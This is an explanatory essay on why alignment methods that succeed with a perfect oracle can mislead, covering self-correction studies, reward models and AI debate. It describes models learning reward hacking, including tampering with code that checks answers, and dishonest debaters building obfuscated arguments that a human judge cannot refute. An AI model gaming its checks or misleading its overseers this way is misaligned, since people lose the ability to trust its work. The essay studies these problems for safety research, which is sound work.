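# Why success with a perfect oracle can mislead about whether an alignment idea will work

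## What an oracle test is and what its success shows

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. Its proposals usually have several parts, and often one part is far harder to obtain than the rest: a judge who can tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, for example, or a detector that catches lies. To find out whether the rest of the idea holds up, researchers put a stand-in where the hard part should go. The stand-in always returns the right output, usually because it reads the answer key. Such a stand-in is an *oracle*, and an *oracle test* is an experiment or proof that replaces one component with an oracle and leaves the rest of the method as it is. (Elsewhere in AI safety the word often means an AI system that only answers questions, which is a different thing.)

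In one method for improving a model that writes programs, a second model criticises each program, and a human judge reads both the program and the criticism and rules the program correct or incorrect. Training then rewards the first model for every program the judge accepts. Good judges are slow and expensive, so a researcher tries the method on programming problems that come with test cases and uses the test results in place of the judge's rulings. If the model improves, the method has passed an oracle test, but this doesn't show whether it would work with a real judge. The real judge, errors included, is the *attainable component*, which means the best version of the replaced part that anyone could have in real use.

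A real judge can be much less accurate than an oracle. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied AI judges that evaluate stronger models' answers. They used the answer key to grade the judges, not to replace them. In one of their five pairings, the judge solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while the model it judged solved 62.5%.

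Researchers run oracle tests mainly for what a failure would show. If a method fails even when one part is perfect, improving that part alone could not have made the method work. Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* gives a simple example, in which a program first draws a box around the cat in a photograph and then identifies its breed. If the second stage still makes mistakes when given a perfect box, the second stage is at fault.

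Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same logic on language models that break down on long tasks. They gave the models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. The models therefore needed no plan and no outside knowledge. Nearly all of them got the first step right, yet even the best in this experiment, answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Better planning could not have cured that. (Models that reason before they answer got much further.)

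A second informative failure concerns reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes a test of the common assumption that models hack because training rewarded some hacks by mistake, so perfect labels would solve the problem. The experimenters gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each contained one faulty test case and prompted it to pass the tests at any cost. They kept only the honest solutions and fine-tuned the model on them with the prompt removed. The model then hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind, probably because many of the honest solutions came with reasoning that focused on passing the tests. "Perfect" here means that the labels came from an AI judge, with manual checks on 146 examples, and the hack rate fell in two other models that had hacked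 a great deal to begin with. The result is still a fair counterexample to the idea that only label quality matters.

### Origins in machine-learning pipelines

Engineers were swapping in perfect components well before alignment researchers took up the practice, and for a more modest purpose. They wanted to know which component of a working system to improve first. In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, Parikh and Zitnick (2011) took software that finds people in photographs and had paid volunteers do the work of one stage or another. When humans picked out heads, torsos and legs, average precision (a standard score between 0 and 1) rose by as much as 0.24 on the harder set of images. When humans judged whether the parts were arranged like a person, the score did not consistently improve, so part detection was the component to improve first.

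The procedure became common advice. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng tells Stanford students, "Plug in ground-truth for each component, and see how accuracy changes," using an invented face-recognition system as the example. Computer-vision researchers also came to call the perfect part an "oracle". For example, the toolbox in Northeastern University's *Diagnosing Human-Object Interaction Detectors* defines a set of errors, repairs each with its own oracle and measures the gain.

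*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) is the most instructive of these studies. It examined a system that writes image captions in three stages. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image, a language model that never receives the image turns the words into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker picks the best candidate. Crowdworkers corrected the output of each stage on 1,000 images, the researchers fed the corrections back into the running system, and other crowdworkers rated the resulting captions.

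| Output that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activity words only | 57.1% |
| Detector, object words only | 69.1% |
| Detector, both | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three stages | 86.9% |

The designers had wrongly expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. Correcting the activity words did not help at all. A drop of seven captions in a thousand is too small to prove harm, but individual cases show how harm can arise. Given a corrected list of words, the language model sometimes produced nonsense such as a woman "holding an office". When workers removed a wrong word from the list for a picture of a teddy bear in glasses, the caption got worse because the language model rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and put a person in the caption instead. Later stages can come to depend on the errors of earlier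 ones, so improving one component may not improve the whole system.

People often treat the score a method reaches with an oracle as its *ceiling*, the most it could achieve if the hard part were solved. Even a perfect reranker, for example, can only choose among the captions it receives, and in 19.2% of cases most workers found no good caption among the top ten. This ceiling is useful because it shows that improving the reranker alone won't produce satisfactory captions 95% of the time.

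Nushi and colleagues also suggested a more ambitious use, in which people simulate a component that nobody has built yet so that designers can judge whether the whole system is feasible. Alignment researchers do something close to this. The test has to show more here than in the captioning study, where the real components existed and the oracle only ranked the options for improving them. In a feasibility study, the test's success is taken as the evidence that the idea is good.

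### How much a pass should raise confidence

That depends on how often bad ideas pass too. Bayes' theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* states it, takes the prior probability of a hypothesis, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Let the hypothesis be that an idea works with attainable components. Give it a prior of 0.2, and suppose that every workable idea passes the oracle test. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

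If 90% of unworkable ideas also pass, the overall probability of a pass is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. A pass then raises the probability that the idea is workable only from 0.2 to 0.2 / 0.92, or about 0.22. If only 20% of unworkable ideas pass, the overall probability of a pass is 0.36, and a pass raises the probability that the idea is workable to about 0.56. A pass would raise it to at least 0.9 only if no more than one in 36 unworkable ideas passed.

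A failure on either test lowers the probability that the idea is workable to zero, because we assumed that no workable idea fails. That assumption is a little too strong, since some methods do worse with a perfect part than with a flawed one. Suppose instead that 5% of workable ideas fail. A failure on the stricter test, which only 20% of unworkable ideas pass, still lowers the probability from 0.2 to about 0.015. A failure on the lenient test lowers it only to about 0.11. An oracle test that almost every idea passes therefore gives weak evidence whether an idea passes or fails, although a failure is still more informative than a pass.

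Before running the test, researchers should therefore estimate how often ideas that do not work would pass it. Most write-ups of a success focus on the idea tested, and readers can easily forget that a rival idea with no chance of working might have scored just as well. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2025) reaches a similar demand by different reasoning in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*. Her "severity requirement" holds that data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Mayo contrasts this requirement with Bayes-factor tests, so it does not support the calculation above, but both approaches give little credit for passing a test that is nearly impossible to fail.

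### Perfect and nearly perfect

One reason unworkable ideas pass an oracle test is that a method can behave very differently with a perfect oracle than with a nearly perfect one. A chain of 100 steps, all of which must be right, succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰ if each step independently succeeds with probability p. At 100% accuracy per step, the chain always succeeds. At 99.9% it succeeds about 90% of the time, at 99% about 37%, and at 95% less than 1%.

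Sinha and colleagues use the formula to calculate how long a chain can get before its chance of success falls to one half. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. At 100% there is no limit. An oracle test covers only this last case, where length makes no difference, so a researcher who has only that result cannot tell how sharply the maximum length drops once accuracy falls below 100%.

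The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that nobody corrects a mistake. Real systems depart from it in both directions. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors in later turns, so that the true decline was steeper than the formula implies. (Reasoning models did not show this effect.)

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that a system can also do much better than the formula predicts. They had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, and drew answers for each move until one led every other by a fixed number of votes. With two candidate answers and a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). For p = 0.99 and a lead of two, the error per step drops from 1 in 100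 to about 1 in 9,800, and the chain of 100 steps then succeeds about 99% of the time. But votes only help when the errors are independent. A judge who falls for a certain kind of bad argument will probably fall for it on every vote, so repeated voting corrects occasional mistakes much better than consistent ones.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of error a component makes. For a judge of answers, the *true positive rate* is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. For a lie detector, the positives are lies, so the rates are the shares of lies and of honest statements that it flags. An oracle has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%. Elasky and colleagues point out that when the judge's verdicts serve as rewards, a false positive teaches the model that flawed reasoning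 is acceptable, whereas rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. In three of their five pairings, adding a critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the share of correct answers it rejected roughly unchanged.

Researchers often simulate an imperfect component by adding *label noise*, or wrong labels, to the data. The simplest way is to flip a fixed share of labels at random, but real errors cluster. For example, Elasky and colleagues found that a judge who hears only from the model defending its own answer tends to agree with it, whether the answer is right or wrong. Small amounts of bad data can also have a disproportionate effect. *Countdown-Code*, which studies models that can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the code that checks it, reports that models can learn reward hacking when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning data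 contains it.

Nushi and colleagues noted that flawless components are not always feasible and proposed testing imperfect repairs by applying only some of the human corrections. *Graded degradation* means repeating an oracle test while making the oracle worse in controlled steps. This at least measures performance at more than one level of oracle quality.

### Three ways a pass misleads

An *answer leak* occurs when the oracle gives the method information about the correct answer that it would not have in real use. In the programming example, the test cases determine the verdict regardless of what the critic wrote, so the method would pass even with a critic that produced gibberish. Ng's face-recognition example has a harmless answer leak. Accuracy rises from 85% to 100% as perfect parts replace real ones, but the last part replaced outputs the final label, so a perfect version of it is always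 right. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge (2026)*, which proposes a way to measure whether AI judges base their verdicts on an image, reports that an oracle with the true answers got the top score everywhere, and rightly treats this only as a check on the scoring code. A useful control is a *guessing baseline*, which keeps the oracle and replaces the method with random guessing. If guessing does nearly as well as the method, the success comes from the oracle.

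A pass also misleads when no one can build a component close enough to the oracle for the method to work. The claim that only engineering remains is then false, however good the result looked.

The remaining problem, *missing pressure or shift*, is that the test leaves out what happens to an imperfect component once a system trains against it or meets unfamiliar inputs. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a search or training process selects outputs that a component scores highly, which also selects for the component's errors. An oracle has no errors to select for, so even the strongest training against it does no harm. The usual attainable substitute is a *reward model*, which is trained on comparisons between outputs to predict which one a rater would prefer. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes the problem when a perfect reward signal exists but is too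 expensive to use throughout training. The reward model used instead is wrong about some situations outside its training data, and the system in training may find and exploit them. Past some point, a higher score from the reward model can go with lower true quality, which is called *over-optimisation*. A common precaution is a *KL penalty*, a term in the training objective that penalises moving a model's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's.) The penalty limits how far training can move the model towards exploiting the reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct them.

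*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs used to test a component and the inputs it receives in use. Training can cause this shift. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction (2026)* proposes a scheme in which an auditor that is cheap to run flags suspicious answers and passes them to a judge. It warns that the judge's accuracy on the flagged answers can differ from its overall accuracy, and that the error rates can drift as the models adapt.

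Distribution shift can also make a method fail when its oracle was perfect throughout. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2021)*, an agent learned to play a video game called CoinRun on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. The reward was exactly right, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* notes, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. The agent performed well in training, but when the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure became rarer as the training levels became more varied. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects further examples in which a correct specification still produced a system that competently pursued the wrong goal.

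## Self-correction by language models: an oracle that gave away the answer

In self-correction, a language model criticises its own answer and then tries again. In 2023 many researchers hoped that this would make models more accurate and safer without outside feedback, and some early studies reported large gains on reasoning problems. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiments and found that the gains depended on an oracle. Without the oracle, self-correction lowered accuracy. This is an unusually clear case of an answer leak, because the same study tested the method with and without the oracle.

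### The loop and its stopping rule

The technique uses three prompts, which ask the model to answer a question, review its answer and write feedback, and answer again with the feedback in view. The last two steps can repeat indefinitely, so the method needs a rule for when to stop. RCI and Reflexion, two well-known methods of the time, used the correct label, which is the answer recorded in the benchmark. They stopped and kept the model's current answer if it matched the label, and otherwise had the model review and answer again.

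The rule can look harmless because the model never sees the label. All it controls is whether the model gets another try.

Huang and colleagues ran the loop on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of mid-2023, for at most two rounds. They used three benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (everyday questions with five options each) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, which the models here had to answer from memory). They then ran it again without labels, so the model itself had to decide whether to keep its answer.

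| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds, with labels | Two rounds, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Accuracy rose in every row with labels and fell in every row without them. Some of the differences are tiny (the HotpotQA set has only 100 questions, so one point is one question), but GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell sharply. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to wrong options that look relevant to the question and a review prompt that makes the model more likely to switch answers.

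The wording of that prompt affects the result. With three review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo lost 0.5 to 1.5 points on GSM8K after two rounds, while Llama-2, a weaker model from Meta, lost 20.5 to 31.5. No prompt produced a gain for either model. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are most useful as a record of how the oracle misled people at the time.

### Why the label helped so much

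A round of self-correction can do two things to accuracy. It can turn wrong answers into right ones, and it can turn right answers into wrong ones. Let x be the accuracy before the round. Let c be the recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that the round corrects, and r the retention rate, the share of correct answers that survive it. Accuracy after the round is then

x·r + (1 − x)·c.

When the loop stops as soon as an answer matches the label, no correct answer goes through another round, so r is exactly 1. Accuracy becomes x + (1 − x)·c, which cannot be lower than x, however bad the model's feedback is.

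*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) calculates how accuracy changes over many rounds if the two rates stay constant. With an oracle, accuracy after t rounds is 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ(1 − x). This approaches 100% for any recovery rate above zero, even if the method fixes only one wrong answer in a hundred per round, though a lower rate takes more rounds.

Without the oracle, accuracy settles where the number of correct answers gained in each round equals the number lost. Setting (1 − x)·c equal to x·(1 − r) gives a final accuracy of c / (1 − r + c), which doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. Suppose the model fixes 20% of its wrong answers each round, so c is 0.2. Its final accuracy is then 100% if it keeps every correct answer, about 95% if it keeps 99% of them, 80% if it keeps 95%, and 67% if it keeps 90%. A model that began at 76% would therefore improve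 slightly if it kept 95% of its correct answers and get worse if it kept 90%, even though it fixes errors equally well in both cases.

The oracle therefore handled the hardest part of the task, knowing which answers to leave alone. On GSM8K without labels, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and when it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a correct one wrong than a wrong one correct. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge the correctness of their own reasoning. An experiment can't show that a model lacks this judgement if the answer key supplies it.

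### A random guesser on the same test

Only the first version of the paper included a guessing baseline. This baseline still used the label to decide when to stop, but replaced the model's review with a random choice among the options not yet tried.

On a five-option question, the guesser starts from the model's first answer. If the loop continues, that answer must have been wrong, so four options remain and a random pick is right one time in four. If the loop continues again, three options remain and the chance is one in three. In general, round k turns an accuracy of x into

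x + (1 − x)/(5 − k).

Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8% on CommonSenseQA, the guesser reaches about 81.9% after one round and 87.9% after two. GPT-3.5's own self-correction reached 89.7%. A guesser that never reads the question therefore gains about 12 of the 14 points that had looked like evidence that the model could reflect on its mistakes.

GPT-4 did worse than the guesser. Starting from GPT-4's initial accuracy of 82.0%, guessing would reach 86.5% after one round and 91.0% after two, whereas GPT-4 reached 85.5%. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a sample of 200 questions, so it began with 36 wrong answers and corrected 7. The guesser would correct 18 on average, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A probable reason is that GPT-4 tends to stick to its first answer. That habit is useful when nobody supplies labels, but here it wastes rounds, because the loop continues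 only when the current answer is wrong.

With n options, each round corrects 1/(n − 1) of the original errors, so the guesser's accuracy rises from x to x + (1 − x)·m/(n − 1) after m rounds. On a five-option test, it reaches 100% after four rounds. A score on a multiple-choice test that uses the labels to decide when to stop therefore means little without the number of rounds allowed.

This baseline is less useful where the answer is free-form. Random guessing would rarely solve a word problem, so it can't explain GPT-3.5's rise from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. One possible explanation is that the model gets several attempts. Huang and colleagues had a slightly earlier version of GPT-3.5 answer each GSM8K question several times and took the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. Accuracy was 76.7% with one answer, 82.5% with three, 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. Voting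 needs no labels, and with six answers it did about as well as self-correction did with an oracle and up to five calls to the model.

A related method, in which three copies of a model criticise one another's answers, also looks weaker once the number of responses is counted. With nine responses it reached 83.0% accuracy, while a simple majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%.

A feedback prompt can also give the model information that the first prompt left out. An earlier study reported that self-correction raised scores on a constrained writing task from 44.0% to 67.0%, but its feedback prompt explained the task more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model's first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

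Researchers still make the original mistake in new settings. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) is about models that draw a box around an object in an image, look at the result and redraw it. The scoring code kept whichever box best overlapped the true one, a choice that requires knowing the answer. On that measure, self-correction seemed to work once a model had been trained for it. The leaked answer also hid how much self-correction harmed a model without that training. Its score seemed to fall by 31 points but fell by 63, from 79.6% to 17.0%, when the box was chosen without using the answer.

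### What a one-bit oracle can still show

Labels can still be useful in a study of self-correction. Correcting an answer requires finding the error and then fixing it, and an experiment without labels can't show which step failed. An oracle that only indicates whether an answer is right gives the model one bit of information, which lets researchers test the fixing separately, much as engineers isolated single stages in captioning and person detection. The test works as long as someone checks how well guessing would do with the same bit.

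*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested self-correction on 709 questions. Each question gives a maths problem, one selected answer and four rationales, and the model must pick the rationale that matches the answer. After its first attempt, the model was told either that its choice was correct and it could confirm or reconsider, or that its choice was incorrect and it should revise. Unlike the 2023 stopping rule, this arrangement lets a model abandon a correct answer, but models rarely did so, keeping between 97% and 99.9% of their correct answers.

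All five models scored higher with this oracle than when they reflected unaided, by between 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 7.4 points (GPT-4o). This comparison slightly overstates the oracle's benefit, because unaided reflection had lowered the accuracy of several models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 82.9% on its first pass, 80.7% after unaided reflection and 87.2% with the oracle.

The recovery rates are more informative. A model that drops its rejected choice and guesses at random among the other three will be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 recovered 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o recovered 33.4%, about the same as guessing, while Mistral Large (17.1%) and Llama 3.1 405B (16.8%) recovered about half that. So only two of the five models fixed errors more often than elimination and guessing would, and the weaker models benefited mostly from being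 told which answers to keep.

Even Claude's advantage disappears in the overall score, because it changed 2.7% of the answers that the oracle had called correct, and these losses outweighed its gains on the wrong ones. A guesser who started from Claude's first answers and guessed again only on the rejected ones would score 82.9 + 17.1/3, or 88.6%, compared with Claude's 87.2%.

A model can score below chance even when it has some relevant knowledge. It gets a question wrong when it favors a wrong option, and it may well choose that option again or the wrong option it ranks next. Tao and colleagues suggest that one bit of information is often too little to change a confident wrong belief. Their data also show that models can find some of their errors. Without help, the models revised wrong answers to these questions 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones, yet accuracy barely changed. On a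 task of rating film reviews from 1 to 10, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. So the weak step differs between tasks and between models, which no experiment without an oracle could have shown.

### Locating the faulty step

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) made a more optimistic claim in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. Their method, Thought-ICS, has a model write its reasoning as a series of separate steps. When a verifier rejects the final answer, the model names the first step that it thinks is wrong. A program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains. The paper reports improvements of 20 to 40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, across eight models and six benchmarks, when the verifier is an oracle.

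The smallest model, LLaMA-3B, went from 20% to 63% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. A model that started at 20% and then guessed among the remaining options would reach about 47% after one round, 73% after two and 100% after three. The result therefore looks impressive only if LLaMA-3B had a single round.

It almost certainly had more. Samanta and colleagues do not state the limit for their own method, but they allowed two of the methods they compared it with up to ten rounds. Their eight models, each given 540 problems, made 18,655 attempts to locate an error, an average of more than four per problem even counting those that needed no correction. The guesser may have an advantage because it remembers which options the oracle rejected, whereas Thought-ICS resumes from an earlier step without such a list. But a guesser with no memory, who picks among all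 four options every time, still gets to about 66% after three rounds. Some questions may have had fewer rounds, since the loop also ends when the model can't find a faulty step. Even so, the GPQA figure is no evidence that LLaMA-3B located its errors.

The reported improvements are measured against ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so they often also include accuracy gained from writing separate steps, before any correction took place. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, GPT-OSS-120B (an open model from OpenAI) scored 24% with ordinary reasoning and 70% with Thought-ICS and the oracle. Its first attempt with separate steps had already scored 65%, so self-correction contributed 5 of the 46 points.

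The table below uses the accuracy of that first attempt as the starting point. It also shows the two-round guesser for GPQA and Samanta and colleagues' results when each model had to verify its own answers.

| Model | GPQA, first attempt | GPQA, oracle | GPQA, own checks | GPQA, guesser with oracle | MATH, first attempt | MATH, oracle | MATH, own checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B | 22% | 63% | 29% | 74% | 9% | 27% | 9% |
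| Qwen-7B | 27% | 66% | 28% | 76% | 39% | 58% | 40% |
| LLaMA-70B | 56% | 73% | 63% | 85% | 37% | 62% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 79% | 69% | 89% | 54% | 73% | 57% |

On GPQA, the two-round guesser beats Thought-ICS for all eight models in the study, including the four not shown here. The MATH columns are better evidence for the method, because they cover the hardest problems of a well-known mathematics benchmark, where guessing has almost no chance of success. With the oracle, the eight models gained between 15 and 25 points on these problems. A version that used the same oracle on ordinary, unsegmented reasoning gained between 0 and 14 points over its own starting accuracy. Splitting reasoning into separate steps therefore seems to help a model use the information that its answer is wrong.

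It is less certain whether they help because the model finds its errors. Samanta and colleagues had three stronger models identify the first faulty step in each solution and compared their answers with the model's own. Retries that began before the faulty step succeeded two to four times as often as retries that kept it, although the overall difference was only about five percentage points. A control that drew whole new solutions until the oracle accepted one would have shown how much of the method's success comes from repetition. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work through structured resampling rather than genuine self-correction.

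Without the oracle, when the models checked their own answers, they gained only 0 to 3 points on MATH, compared with 15 to 25 with the oracle. A single self-check accepted 66.9% of correct answers and 31.7% of wrong ones. The correction loop then made 10.9% of the initially correct answers wrong and fixed 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Requiring nine checks to agree before changing an answer lowered these rates to 6.0% and 3.5%.

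The results in the table include a safeguard that restores the first answer whenever the loop ends without the model accepting a new one. This made the method modestly useful for most of the larger models. But in practice the method has to rely on the model's own judgement, and almost all of the gain seen with the oracle on MATH depended on better judgement than that.

### Models trained to reason

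Since 2025, much of the interest has moved to models trained to reason at length before answering. These models often check and revise their work as they reason, so one might expect them to be able to correct themselves in a way the models of 2023 could not.

*First Try Matters* (2025) examines that reasoning by finding where a model first reaches a candidate answer and treating everything after it as reflection. Most reflections confirmed the existing answer, and the share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, whereas an effective check would require the opposite. These models' high accuracy seems to come mainly from the reasoning that leads to the first candidate.

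Asking a model to review its answer in a separate step adds little. In the experiments by Tao and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 went from 94.8% to 95.3% on the rationale questions, and over ten repeated runs it did no better after seeing its first answer than when it answered afresh. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. These changes are far smaller than the sharp drops of 2023, so reviewing at least does little harm to the newer models' accuracy. Human annotators who followed the same procedure improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average, which shows that review can improve answers to these questions, at least for people who started lower than the best models.

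There are exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B gained a few points from Thought-ICS when it did its own checking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model of this kind, did slightly better on a test of temporal reasoning when it saw its earlier answer than when it started over (54.8% against 53.0%).

Small gains like these need careful interpretation even when no label is involved. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that a revision can raise the score just by fixing an answer's format. If the first answer is correct but the marking program can't read it until it is revised, the model appears to have corrected itself although its conclusion never changed. The study separates the part of each measured gain due to content from the parts due to format. It also cites an earlier survey in which reliable error detection was the recurring condition for self-correction to work.

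*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gives small models the correct answer itself, which is more than one bit, and asks them to find the flaws in their reasoning. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can repair an argument when it knows the correct conclusion, though it would be useless for measuring accuracy. Beyond a certain length, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy in both ordinary and reasoning models. The newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.2, and stronger ones have appeared since, so we can't tell from these results whether self-correction without labels will remain this weak.

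## AI debate: proofs that assume ideal debaters and a reliable judge

Self-correction failed without labels because models were poor judges of their own answers. AI debate gives the judging to someone else and adds an opponent who tries to expose mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Much of the case for debate rests on mathematical proofs, which are also oracle tests because they replace real debaters or real human judgement with perfect versions.

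### The game and its theorem

Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both systems improve by playing against copies of themselves. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to a point that is easy to settle, rather than weigh everything that matters about Alaska and Bali.

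Irving and colleagues backed the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If one AI proposes solutions and this judge checks them, they can settle problems in NP, the class whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Debate with optimal play and a polynomial number of statements extends this to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

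For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰. She states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge then only has to test whether that number is prime.

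Bob can play his part only if he knows in every round which half contains the error. The theorem ensures this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes that the judge always rules correctly on the final statement. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies and said that whether debate works with people was a question for experiments.

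### One false step in a thousand

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported what happened when people played the game, mostly on physics problems. They fixed several weaknesses by changing the rules. For example, they introduced cross-examination to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of an earlier statement. The opponent questions a copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has continued. But they found no fix for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments for a false conclusion where both sides know that something is wrong but neither can find it.

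Suppose an argument has 1,000 plausible steps, all of which must hold, and one is false. An ideal opponent names the false step at once, the judge checks it, and the debate ends. A real opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still have to search for the false step. If the judge has time to check ten steps and the opponent picks them at random, the chance of finding it is 1%. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help, even though ten rounds narrow 1,000 steps to one, because an opponent who has to guess the right half each time succeeds in only about one in 1,000 debates.

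The judge can't simply distrust every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because a sound argument looks almost the same as one with a hidden flaw. Suppose the judge initially considers an argument equally likely to be sound or to have one false step. If ten random checks find no error, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to only 50.25%. Random checks are much more useful if the conclusion holds unless at least 100 steps are false, since ten checks would then expose a bad argument about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are robust in this way or small enough to search.

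Such arguments are easy to make. A debater defending a false answer picks a related claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater asserts the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the procedure with other claims. If the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000, so the argument almost certainly contains at least one false premise, but the debater doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. They described their earlier hope, that debaters could find their way through huge arguments by exploring small parts of them, as "overly optimistic".

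### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocol, an honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her argument and Bob names a step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

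This solves the example above because Bob can now check all 1,000 steps himself, but it relies on two added assumptions. One is that Alice can write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-checkable form of a computation can be hopelessly long even when the form the AI uses is short. Barnes and Christiano had seen the same difficulty with people. An expert can be justifiably confident in many conclusions without being able to write out, in any reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify.

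The other assumption is that both debaters can predict human judgement. Formally, they can consult the same oracle as the judge. If Bob's predictions are instead 99% accurate on each step, he will flag about ten of the 999 correct steps, and probably the false one too. If he can't tell which of these eleven objections is strongest, he names the real flaw only about 9% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be attributing too much power to the debaters, and they leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

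*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate meant to work without the written-out argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim until a human can judge what is left. Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she has the direction right.

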